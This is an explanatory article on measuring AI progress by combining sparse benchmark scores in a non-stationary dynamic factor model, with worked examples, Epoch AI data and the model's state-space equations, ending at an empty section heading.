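# Estimating the trend in AI capability from many benchmarks with a non-stationary dynamic factor model

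## Why one trend has to be estimated from many benchmarks

A non-stationary dynamic factor model treats many time series as noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities that change over time and have no fixed level to return to. Economists use such models to separate an economy's long-run growth from its short-run swings. Measuring progress in artificial intelligence is a similar problem. Developers and independent testers publish AI models' scores on many tests, but nobody observes capability directly, so any answer to whether progress is speeding up depends on how one infers it from the scores.

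A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is usually the percentage of tasks that an AI model gets right. For example, MMLU consists of about 16,000 exam-style questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to real software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, describes three stages in the relation between score and capability. In the first, AI models are far too weak for the tasks and all score at the level of guessing, which is 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and often 0% elsewhere. In the second, better models get visibly better scores. In the third, called saturation, the leading models all score close to 100%, so the results no longer show the differences between them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measures saturation by the standard deviation of scores among AI models released at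 about the same time. A benchmark saturates as that standard deviation approaches zero.

A benchmark is informative for only a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts this period at years or even months for most benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers built to be hard for AI, the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. GPQA is a set of expert-written science questions from the end of 2023. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed* dates its saturation to the winter of 2025 and calls that two-year lifespan impressive. Estimating a trend over five years or more therefore requires joining several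 benchmarks.

### What goes wrong with a plain average

The obvious way to join the benchmarks into one trend is to average the available scores. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that testers run each year's best AI model on the benchmarks then in use.

| Year | Easy benchmark | Middling benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | – | 60% |
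| 2 | 90% | 55% | – | 72.5% |
| 3 | – | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | – | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |

Each year's AI model scores higher than its predecessor on every benchmark run on both, yet the average score drops by 32.5 points between years 2 and 3. The drop comes entirely from the change of benchmarks. Testers stopped running the easy one because they no longer learned much from it, and they started running a hard one. If they had run all three in both years, and the models had scored 2% on the hard benchmark in year 2 and 97% on the easy one in year 3, the average would have risen from 49% to 59%.

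Averaging only the changes on benchmarks that appear in two successive years partly fixes the problem. It gives gains of 12.5, 15 and 12.5 points, which is much closer to the truth. But the middle gain now depends on one benchmark, and if its questions had leaked into training data that year, the full increase in scores from the leak would be included in the trend. This method also treats a point gained on the easy benchmark, where scores are already near the maximum, as equal to a point gained on the hard one.

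Real tables have far more empty cells than the invented one. Krakauer's covers 39 AI models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, with 42% of the cells filled. Coverage ranges from 77% for MMLU to 21% for SWE-bench Verified. Testers seldom run old benchmarks on new AI models, and the new benchmarks did not exist when the old AI models came out, so the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 6% of the cells are filled, and the latest scores on eight of the older question-answering benchmarks belong to AI models from mid-2024 or before. Some researchers screen benchmarks for overlap. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services,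 includes a benchmark only if it has at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and the scores after that date have a standard deviation of at least ten percentage points.

### Common factor, loadings and the idiosyncratic component

A factor model arranges the same patchy table by time. The results on one benchmark, in date order, form a benchmark series, and many such series over the same months or quarters form a panel. The model splits each series into two parts. One part follows the common factor, an unobserved quantity that moves many series at once. The other is the idiosyncratic component, which covers measurement error and whatever is peculiar to that benchmark.

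A benchmark's loading is how strongly its score responds to the common factor. If the factor rises by one unit, a benchmark with a loading of 8 should gain 8 points and one with a loading of 2 should gain 2. If the first gains 11 points, the extra 3 belong to its idiosyncratic component. Each benchmark also has its own expected level, so a score of 10% on a new, hard benchmark need not lower the estimated factor, because 10% may be the expected score at the current level of capability. That expected level is estimated from periods in which the new benchmark overlaps with older ones.

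There is some evidence for a common factor. Among the 19 AI models with complete results on five well-known benchmarks, Krakauer found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. Krakauer also cautions that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across the years whatever they measure. To address this, *One Capability or Many* (2026) regresses each benchmark on release date and refits its factor model to the residuals. This is a sensible way to check whether benchmarks have anything in common besides a trend over time, but it removes the shared rise that a trend estimate is meant to measure.

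### Stationary series, random walks and the case for levels

A stationary series fluctuates around a fixed level, so the effect of a shock fades. If half of any deviation survives into the next month, a shock of 8 points shrinks to 4 after one month, 2 after two and 1 after three. In a random walk, the simplest non-stationary series, each month's value is last month's value plus a new shock. The series has no level to return to, so a shock of 8 points still contributes all 8 points ten years later. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, so after 16 months it is four times the typical monthly shock. Adding a constant average gain per month, known as drift, makes the random walk a reasonable first description of AI capability, which rises at an uneven pace and seldom loses its gains.

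The common factor can contain both a lasting part, called the common trend, and a part whose shocks fade, called the transitory component. For example, if testers happened to run mostly small AI models in one quarter, many series would fall together and then recover.

Much applied work avoids non-stationary series. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) describes the common approach. Researchers transform each series until it looks stationary, often by replacing levels with changes. They then extract principal components (the weighted combinations that capture most of the variation) and fit a dynamic equation to them. This is convenient, and it reduces the risk of mistaking a chance correlation for a real relationship, since two unrelated random walks often look strongly correlated over a short sample. But it also discards much of the information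 useful for studying lasting trends.

Converting benchmark scores to monthly changes discards information about their long-run relationship. Two benchmarks that follow the same trend can diverge for some months but not permanently, which econometricians call cointegration. The levels show the gap between them opening and closing, while the monthly changes show only which one rose faster. *Common Factors, Trends, and Cycles in Large Datasets* (Barigozzi and Luciani, 2017) bases its case for using non-stationary data on this point, and treats common trends and cointegration as two descriptions of the same fact.

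Changes are also noisier than levels. Suppose that capability growth adds 1 point a month to a score, and that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A monthly change contains two such errors, with a combined standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so the 1-point gain is hard to detect. Over two years the level rises by 24 points, while the standard deviation of the error in each measurement is still 3 points. In principle, a statistician can recover everything except the starting level from the changes by modelling how each error reappears with the opposite sign a month later. Principal components of the changes do not account for this pattern.

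Using monthly changes also discards scores when the panel is sparse, because a change can be computed only when a benchmark has scores in two consecutive months. If 42% of the cells held a score, scattered at random, only about 18% of the pairs of consecutive months would be complete, and scores with no neighbour could not be used.

### Where the method comes from

Ruiz and Poncela (2022), in *Factor Extraction in Dynamic Factor Models*, trace the popularity of these models to Geweke (1977) and to Sargent and Sims (1977), who used a few hidden factors to describe the joint movement of many economic series. A well-known early application is the coincident index of Stock and Watson (1989), which summarises the state of the business cycle. *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) re-estimates a simplified version with one factor behind production, sales, income and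 hours worked. It extracts the factor with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates its estimate of a hidden quantity as each new observation arrives.

Central banks later adopted factor models for uses including nowcasting, which means estimating current economic growth before the official figure is published. Nowcasters work with indicators that arrive on different dates, at different frequencies and with gaps. Bańbura and Modugno (2014) showed how to estimate a factor model by maximum likelihood with any pattern of missing data. A panel of benchmarks is structured much like a nowcaster's data but has more gaps.

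The theory for lasting trends came from a separate line of work. Bai (2004) developed estimators for common trends in large non-stationary panels. In the same year, Bai and Ng took principal components of the changes, summed them back into levels, and tested the common and idiosyncratic parts separately for lasting shocks. In 2017, Barigozzi and Luciani replaced this with an estimator that works on the levels. It combines the Kalman smoother, which uses the whole sample to estimate the factors at each date, with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the factors and estimating the parameters. Their method does not require the common trend to be a random walk, and it allows individual series to have lasting trends of their own. They applied it to a large panel of US quarterly data and estimated that output growth since 2010 was about half a percentage point a year higher than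 the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Philadelphia Fed had estimated.

Barigozzi and Luciani stress that consistently separating common from idiosyncratic movements requires a large number of series, and a few dozen patchy benchmarks are not many. Ruiz and Poncela show that Kalman estimates of a factor differ little from principal components estimates in large stationary panels. Past observations get substantial weight in the Kalman estimates when the factor is close to non-stationary, when the series are few or when the loadings are small relative to the noise. A benchmark panel meets at least the first two conditions, so modelling the dynamics should help more here than it usually does in macroeconomics, provided that the assumed dynamics are roughly right.

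### The Epoch Capabilities Index, and what it leaves out

The main existing way to combine AI benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It gives each AI model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a single statistical fit estimates all these numbers together, which puts AI models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150 (at its medium reasoning setting, according to the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). These anchors are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that only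 comparisons between values are meaningful, that the scale has no maximum, and that an AI model's value can shift slightly when results for other AI models are added.

The ECI solves the averaging problem, but its fit does not use release dates, and analysts look for a trend afterwards. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, draw a line through the capability estimates of the AI models that were the best at their release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* likewise starts from finished ECI values. An advantage of this order is that a steady rise in the index cannot result from an assumption that progress is steady. The disadvantage is that the first step ignores relevant information. The estimate for an AI model with only four scores does not draw on how capable its predecessors and successors were, and a line through finished estimates does not by itself account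 for their uncertainty. Ho and colleagues call their procedure for detecting accelerations "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that time-series methods might do better.

No published non-stationary dynamic factor model of AI benchmarks appears to exist as of December 2026. More broadly, *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that "no standard pipeline" in AI evaluation treats ability as varying over time, although political scientists have long used a random walk to track the positions of US Supreme Court justices. What the method could do for AI therefore has to be inferred from econometric results and related capability estimates.

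Two of those estimates come fairly close. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits ability and its path over time in one step, but it uses only tasks from one organisation, METR, and makes ability a smooth function of release date. Linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating paths fitted those data about equally well but gave different forecasts. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a broad set of benchmarks and builds in a weak assumption that each release in a family of AI models improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. Repeated runs on the sparse table found conflicting sets of skills without this assumption, but all found the same set once it was included. The method still extrapolates the trend in a separate step.

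## Turning benchmark results into time series

Each row in Epoch AI's benchmark data gives one AI model's score on one benchmark. For example, one row records that GPT-5 mini, released on 7 August 2025 and run at medium reasoning effort, scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Another row gives the same AI model 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. A dynamic factor model needs one value for each benchmark in each period, so an analyst has to decide how long a period is, which date a score belongs to, which AI models count and which of their scores to use. These decisions can create or hide the jumps that the factor model should detect.

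### Periods and dates

Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, so up to August 2026 they span 44 months but only 15 quarters, the last one incomplete. Fifteen observations are very few for estimating how fast shocks fade, and a quarterly series cannot show whether a rise took one month or three. Monthly series have uneven coverage. Epoch's table of ECI values has 13 AI models from April 2026, one from January 2026 and none from October 2023. For a factor model, uneven coverage is a smaller problem than the drawbacks of quarterly data, because the Kalman filter can skip empty months.

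The natural date for a score is the AI model's release date, because testers often run old models on new benchmarks. Suppose they run GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a benchmark published in 2025, and it scores low. Dating that score to 2025 would make it look like a loss of capability, whereas using the release date extends the series back to before the benchmark existed. Epoch AI links every score to the model's release date. It tests older models as well as new ones, and often adds the new ones on the day of release.

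The test date still matters. Epoch AI found that companies hosting open AI models run newly released ones noticeably worse than established ones, because of bugs that they fix over time, so a score from the first week can be lower than one from three months later. Test dates are also needed to check whether the method would have caught a change at the time, because they show which scores existed then. A good dataset records both the release date and the test date. Some release dates are wrong or ambiguous. Epoch's table lists an AI model labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" under 25 January 2024, which is in a different quarter from its label.

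### Which AI models, and which of their scores

Including every AI model gives the fullest panel, but the monthly average then depends on which kinds of AI models developers released that month. Epoch AI's table has one release for August 2024, a version of GPT-4o with an ECI of 129. It has twelve for September, including o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models (AI models that work through a problem at length before answering). The highest ECI so far rose from 130 to 136.6 in September, the largest single step since GPT-4. But seven of the twelve releases were from Alibaba, most of them small AI models, and the average ECI of all twelve was 119.6. A factor fitted to monthly averages would therefore fall by more than nine points in a month when the highest ECI rose.

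Restricting the panel to the main releases of a few developers removes most of this problem. Restricting it to frontier models goes further but leaves little data. From GPT-4 to August 2026, only 18 AI models in the table had a higher ECI than every model released before them. Each came out in a different month, so the other 24 months have no frontier release.

An AI model can also have several scores on one benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the score depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the AI model its instructions and tools. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores on simpler benchmarks vary less. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% under different prompts and sampling settings. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about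 as much, so noise alone could explain the range.

Scores from different sources may not be comparable. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch's own 16 runs averaged 55%, with an error of 3 points. A series that switched from Anthropic's score to Epoch's would show a false drop of ten points. A factor model can avoid this by treating the two sources as separate benchmark series, each with its own expected level.

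According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI uses an AI model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning efforts and hosting companies, but keeps versions released on different days separate. Taking the highest score is reasonable if the aim is to measure the most an AI model can do. It has a drawback in a time series, because recent AI models come with more reasoning settings than older ones, and the highest of many scores is more likely to be a lucky one. Using a fixed setting avoids this, but "medium effort" may not mean the same thing for different AI models.

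### Epoch's four preparations of the data

For its April 2026 report on whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI prepared each of its capability measures in four ways:

- **Best on release** keeps only AI models that beat every earlier one.
- **Named releases** keeps the main numbered AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- **Daily maximum** gives every day the best value so far.
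- **Daily interpolation** draws a straight line from each record to the next.

In a factor model, these preparations would apply to each benchmark series separately, but ECI values are enough to show how the preparations affect timing. The table covers the months when reasoning models arrived. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 on 20 June 2024, o1-mini reached 136.6 on 12 September and o1 reached 142.7 on 17 December.

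| End of month, 2024 | Best on release | Daily maximum | Daily interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 130.0 | 130.0 | 130.8 |
| July | – | 130.0 | 133.2 |
| August | – | 130.0 | 135.7 |
| September | 136.6 | 136.6 | 137.8 |
| October | – | 136.6 | 139.7 |
| November | – | 136.6 | 141.6 |
| December | 142.7 | 142.7 | 142.9 |

The daily maximum shows two sudden jumps in the half-year and no change between them. Interpolating between the same records produces a steady climb that starts in June, twelve weeks before o1-mini came out, and puts most of the September jump in July and August. Interpolated data are therefore unsuitable for dating a jump or distinguishing it from a change in slope. The July value also depends on a score that nobody had in July. Best on release leaves the months between records empty, so the factor model has to estimate what happened in them.

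With named releases, values can go down as well as up. Claude Opus 4, for example, came out with an ECI of 143.0 five weeks after o3 reached 147.1. The timing also depends on which AI models count as minor variants. For example, if o1-mini and o1-preview count as minor variants, the arrival of reasoning models moves from September to December.

Epoch fitted trend lines to the data by least squares, and its main conclusions held under all four preparations. That is reassuring for this use, but a factor model also relies on how errors behave from one month to the next, which differs greatly between the preparations.

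### Why a running maximum is biased

Suppose that several AI models would all score 60% on a benchmark without measurement error, and that each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected value of the best of *n* scores is 60 + 3*e*ₙ, where *e*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. Since *e*ₙ is 0.56 for two scores and 1.54 for ten, the best of two averages 61.7% and the best of ten averages 64.6%, a difference of almost three points even though the models are equally capable.

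The same thing happens over time. If two such models come out every month, the record averages 61.7% after one month, 63.1% after two and 64.9% after six, even though capability has not changed. Real growth weakens the effect, because better models soon overtake old lucky scores. With steady growth and a steady number of releases, the record is too high by a roughly constant amount, which does not affect the slope. The slope is wrong when the number of releases changes, and the number of frontier releases has changed a lot. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

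Some of those changes are smaller than the measurement error. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with an ECI of 162.5, 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, but its 90% interval in Epoch AI's table runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Luck could easily have decided which of the two held the record. Averaging repeated runs reduces the bias, but it does not remove errors that come from the scaffold or the choice of benchmarks. Selecting AI models by name addresses the cause of the bias, because the rule does not use the scores. Scores can still affect the selection indirectly, since developers know their own results when they name an AI model, but of Epoch's four preparations this one seems the best suited to a factor model.

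A running maximum has a second bias, which would remain even if every score were exact. The record is out of date between releases, and more so when releases are rare. Suppose the true frontier rises by a constant 10 points a year. If a new record comes once a year, the current one is on average six months old and 5 points too low. If records come every seven weeks, the average age is three and a half weeks and the shortfall is 0.7 points. Switching from yearly records to one every seven weeks therefore adds about 4 points to the daily maximum, which looks like a burst of progress. Epoch AI included the interpolated version to stop more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

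### Repeated values and dependent errors

Carrying records forward also breaks the basic factor model's assumption that the measurement error in one month is unrelated to the error in the next. If capability rises by 1 point a month and records come every six months, the carried value is correct in the first month, too low by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points in the following months, and then correct again, so each month's error is predictable from the previous month's.

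Adding more benchmarks does not solve this, because the same few AI models hold the records on many benchmarks at once, so the flat stretches and steps in those series coincide. The estimated common factor would therefore show months of stagnation followed by a jump, even where capability grew steadily.

Repetition also makes the estimates look too precise. The daily maximum repeats GPT-4's ECI for 352 days. Treating these as 352 independent measurements would shrink the width of GPT-4's 90% interval from about 9 points to half a point, even though they all describe one AI model. It is better to enter each score once, in the month of release, and leave the other months empty.

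### The size of the panel

According to Epoch AI, the ECI now draws on 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in its earlier overview, and reports values for 264 AI models. The old and new versions of FrontierMath count as separate benchmarks. Epoch AI added seven benchmarks in a single update in mid-2026. Many series are therefore short and begin near the end of the sample. Epoch AI leaves out AI models from before 2023 because the data are too sparse.

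With 59 benchmarks and 44 months, a monthly panel has 2,596 cells. If all 18 record-setting AI models had scores on 20 benchmarks each, they would fill 360 cells, or 14%. Coverage is typically lower than that, and the AI models in the dataset of Ho and colleagues had between seven and eight scores on average. Adding AI models from behind the frontier fills more cells, but each series then mixes frontier and non-frontier models.

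Arranging scores by month has the advantage of creating more overlaps between benchmarks than the ECI's arrangement by AI model. The ECI can compare two benchmarks directly only through AI models tested on both, and such overlaps are limited. When Epoch AI looked for a set of benchmarks in which every pair shared at least five AI models, the largest it found had 17 benchmarks. In a monthly panel, two benchmarks overlap if they have scores in the same month, even from different AI models. But this relies on the AI models tested that month being about equally capable. If testers run one benchmark on leading AI models and another on small ones, the estimated levels of the two benchmarks will include the difference in the models' capability, and will be misleading if testers later change which AI models they run each benchmark on.

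The panel can also include AI models that the ECI excludes. Epoch AI requires each AI model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and faulty questions, whereas a factor model can use an AI model with a single score.

### Harmless and selective gaps

If a cell is empty for a reason unrelated to the score it would have held, the only harm is the lost information. This is mostly the case for months without a release and for benchmarks that were too expensive to run.

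Gaps that depend on scores already recorded are also manageable. When testers drop a saturated benchmark, its earlier high scores remain in the panel, so a factor model fitted to all the data by maximum likelihood can account for their decision, as long as it describes scores near the ceiling correctly. The same reasoning covers much of how testers choose which AI models to test, because Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases, which it can usually recognise from other results.

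Gaps in the data are harmful when they depend on the missing score itself. Suppose a developer tests an AI model on ten benchmarks, where the scores differ from those its capability implies by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the five best scores relative to expectation, the published scores will be 2.2 points too high on average. The factor model cannot average this bias away, because most of that month's errors are positive and look like a rise in the common factor.

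Developers have ample opportunity for such selection when they announce AI models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 AI models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in the announcements of only one developer and 38.5% in those of only one AI model. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A panel built from announcements alone would therefore consist largely of series with one or two values. Developers had also created or helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own AI models. These figures do not prove that developers hide poor results, since Baack and colleagues had no access to unpublished scores and a specialised AI model may need specialised tests.

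Ho and colleagues tested for bias using benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared capability estimates from nine benchmarks on which leading developers had publicly reported scores with estimates from ten on which they had not. Estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the rate they estimated. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so the result was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a bias of a few months. It also cannot separate the effect of selective reporting from that of training aimed at particular benchmarks, or show whether either has grown over time. Growth in the bias matters most for a trend estimate, because a constant bias changes the estimated level of capability but not its growth rate.

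The bias may change over time because the mix of sources does. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results, and it limits the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer. Of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, 13 come from Epoch's own tests, 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 from developers' reports. The last group consists mostly of older benchmarks such as HellaSwag and MMLU, so developers' own scores carry more weight in the early part of the panel. If those scores are too high, the trend starts too high and the estimated growth since then is too low. An analyst can check this by refitting the model without the 14 series, but that removes much of the evidence about 2023.

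## The equations of the model

Once each cell of the panel holds at most one score, five equations can describe how the scores arise. One relates the scores to the hidden quantities, and the other four describe how those quantities change from month to month. Together, they put the model in state-space form.

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Score | *y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ *f*ₜ + *ξ*ᵢₜ |
| Common factor | *f*ₜ = *τ*ₜ + *c*ₜ |
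| Common trend | *τ*ₜ = *τ*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ |
| Slope | *g*ₜ = *g*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ |
| Transitory component | *c*ₜ = *φ* *c*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ |

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the score on benchmark *i* in month *t*. The constant *a*ᵢ is the expected score when the common factor *f*ₜ is zero, *λ*ᵢ is the loading and *ξ*ᵢₜ is the idiosyncratic component. If a benchmark has a constant of 40 and a loading of 8, its expected score when the factor is 3 is 40 + 8 × 3 = 64%.

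The common factor is the sum of the common trend *τ*ₜ and the transitory component *c*ₜ. Each month the trend rises by the slope *g*, which is the expected monthly progress, plus a trend shock *u*ₜ. The slope can also change, through the slope shock *v*ₜ. A share *φ* (between 0 and 1) of the transitory component carries over into the next month, and a new transitory shock *w*ₜ adds to it. The shocks average zero and are unrelated to one another and to earlier shocks.

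Removing some of the shocks gives simpler models. Without slope shocks, the trend is a random walk with constant drift. With neither kind of shock, it is a straight line, like the lines analysts draw through finished capability estimates. With slope shocks but no trend shocks, it is a curve that can bend but never jumps.

The next table shows the changes in the common factor after one shock of each kind, assuming that half of the transitory component remains each month.

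| Shock | Same month | 1 month later | 3 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend shock of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope shock of 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Transitory shock of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0002 |

A trend shock has a permanent effect of constant size, a slope shock has a permanent effect that keeps growing, and the effect of a transitory shock fades. In the first month, a trend shock and a transitory shock of the same size change each benchmark's scores equally, because both act through that benchmark's loading. Telling them apart therefore requires scores from later months, and adding benchmarks does not help.

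An idiosyncratic shock does not change the factor at all. In the simplest version of the model it affects one benchmark for one month.

### Cointegration between two benchmarks

A second benchmark has a constant of 5 and a loading of 2. When the factor rises from 3 to 5, the first benchmark goes from 64% to 80% and the second from 11% to 15%. The difference between them widens from 53 to 65 points, and will keep widening as long as the factor rises. But the first score minus four times the second stays at 20. Four is the ratio of the loadings, so the common factor cancels out of this combination.

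With measurement errors, this weighted difference fluctuates around 20. If the errors are independent and have standard deviations of 3 points on the first benchmark and 1 on the second, the weighted difference has a standard deviation of 5, which does not grow with time. The two series are cointegrated because each wanders without limit, but this combination keeps returning to a fixed level. Ten benchmarks with a single shared trend have nine linearly independent combinations of this kind.

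Cointegration makes it possible to join benchmarks from different years. If testers stop running the first benchmark, a score of 15% on the second still implies that the score on the first would be near 80%. The implied value has a standard error of 4 points, because the calculation multiplies the second benchmark's error by four.

The method depends on the relation staying the same. If some of the second benchmark's questions leak and its score permanently rises by 3 points, the weighted difference drops from 20 to 8 and stays there. An analyst who knows about the leak can correct for it by changing the constant. But if small changes like this keep accumulating, the second benchmark has its own random walk, and no weighted difference between the two returns to a fixed level.

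### Sign, scale and origin

The scores do not determine the factor's sign, scale or origin, so the analyst has to fix them by convention. For example, multiplying the factor by 10 and adding 100 turns 3 into 130 and 5 into 150. If the first benchmark's loading also changes from 8 to 0.8 and its constant from 40 to −40, the expected scores are still 64% and 80%. Multiplying the factor by a negative number, with the loadings and constants adjusted to match, also leaves the expected scores unchanged, but the factor then falls as AI models improve.

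Ho and colleagues fix the zero point and unit of the scale by setting the slope of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. Without such a rule, estimates from different fits are hard to compare. Epoch AI first makes the benchmark difficulties sum to zero and the geometric mean of the slopes equal 1, then converts the results to the scale set by its two anchor models.

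Under the second approach, the anchor models' scores have no uncertainty, and every other AI model's interval describes its position relative to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart by definition. If an analyst anchored a common trend at those models' release months in the same way, the average monthly gain between June 2024 and August 2025 would also be fixed. Any uncertainty about progress in that period would then appear as uncertainty about progress in all other periods.

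The ratio of growth rates in two periods does not depend on the anchors, because changing the scale multiplies both rates by the same number. Comparing growth rates between two indices requires a common unit, such as the standard deviation. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares its own capability measure with the ECI, which uses a different set of benchmarks. The two measures have a correlation of 0.95 across 118 AI model versions. On the 93 versions used for the paper's main comparison, the frontier grew by 1.24 standard deviations a year on the paper's measure and 1.16 on the ECI.

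Anchors cannot establish that equal steps of the factor are equal amounts of progress. The linear equation assumes they are, and a different curve between capability and scores would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear case of such stretching when they reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long human professionals take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

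Nguyen and Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less additional capability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that is linear in the logarithm of the time horizon would bend when measured in difficulty. So whether progress has accelerated can depend on the choice of scale, even after the anchors fix the sign, unit and origin.

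### The general form

The model for benchmarks is a small and in some ways unusual relative of the one that economists use. Barigozzi and Luciani (2019), in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Non-Stationary Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, write the general form as follows:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Observed series | *x*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢₜ + *β*ᵢₜ *t* + *b*ᵢ₀′ *f*ₜ + … + *b*ᵢₛ′ *f*ₜ₋ₛ + *ξ*ᵢₜ |
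| Common factors | *f*ₜ = *A*₁ *f*ₜ₋₁ + … + *A*ₚ *f*ₜ₋ₚ + *u*ₜ |
| Idiosyncratic component | *ξ*ᵢₜ = *ρ*ᵢ *ξ*ᵢₜ₋₁ + *e*ᵢₜ |
| Intercept | *α*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢₜ₋₁ + *ω*ᵢₜ |
| Slope of the series | *β*ᵢₜ = *β*ᵢₜ₋₁ + *η*ᵢₜ |

In these equations, *f*ₜ is a list of several factors and *u*ₜ is a list of shocks to them. The product *b*ᵢ₀′ *f*ₜ is the sum of the factors, each multiplied by its loading. The matrices *A*₁ to *A*ₚ describe how the factors depend on their own past and on each other's. The coefficient *ρ*ᵢ is the share of an idiosyncratic shock that remains in the next period. When *ρ*ᵢ equals 1, the series has its own random walk.

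The loadings on earlier months, up to *b*ᵢₛ, allow a series to respond with a delay, as employment does when output falls. They are less necessary for benchmarks, because a score reflects only the AI model tested and the panel dates the score by that model's release.

With several factors, economists can also separate lasting from transitory movements in a way that a single factor does not allow. If two factors share one lasting trend, some combination of them is stationary, and this is the common cycle. In their 2017 version, Barigozzi and Luciani take the trend to be the leading principal component of the estimated factors and the cycle to be the part orthogonal to it, without specifying an equation for either. This works because series respond to the trend and the cycle in different proportions. In the benchmark model the proportion is the same for every series, so the separation depends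 entirely on the equations assumed for *τ*ₜ and *c*ₜ.

The general form also treats steady growth differently. It gives each series its own slope, and the 2017 version is explicitly defined without a shared deterministic trend. This makes sense for an economy, where prices and output grow for different reasons. But for benchmarks, the steady rise is most of what the analyst wants to measure, so it has to belong to the common trend.

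A model cannot freely include both a slope for the common trend and a separate slope for each benchmark. If the common trend rose by 1 unit a month less, and each benchmark gained a slope of its own equal to its loading, the expected scores would be the same. The benchmark model therefore leaves out the individual slopes.

The slope equation from the general form would also cause problems in the benchmark model because it multiplies the slope by the time index *t*. A slope shock of 0.1 in month 40 would raise the series by 4 points immediately, as if the new slope had applied from the start. In the benchmark model, the same shock adds 0.1 in the following month and another 0.1 in each month after that. This gradual effect is needed to distinguish a change in the pace of progress from a jump.

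Barigozzi and Luciani prove that the Kalman smoother's estimates approach the truth in large panels, but they assume that the monthly changes in the factors are stationary. If the common slope follows a random walk, these changes are not stationary, and the factor must be differenced twice to become stationary. The smoother can still estimate such a trend, but the proof does not cover it. With a constant common slope, the monthly changes in the trend are stationary, as the proof assumes.

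### Benchmarks with lasting trends of their own

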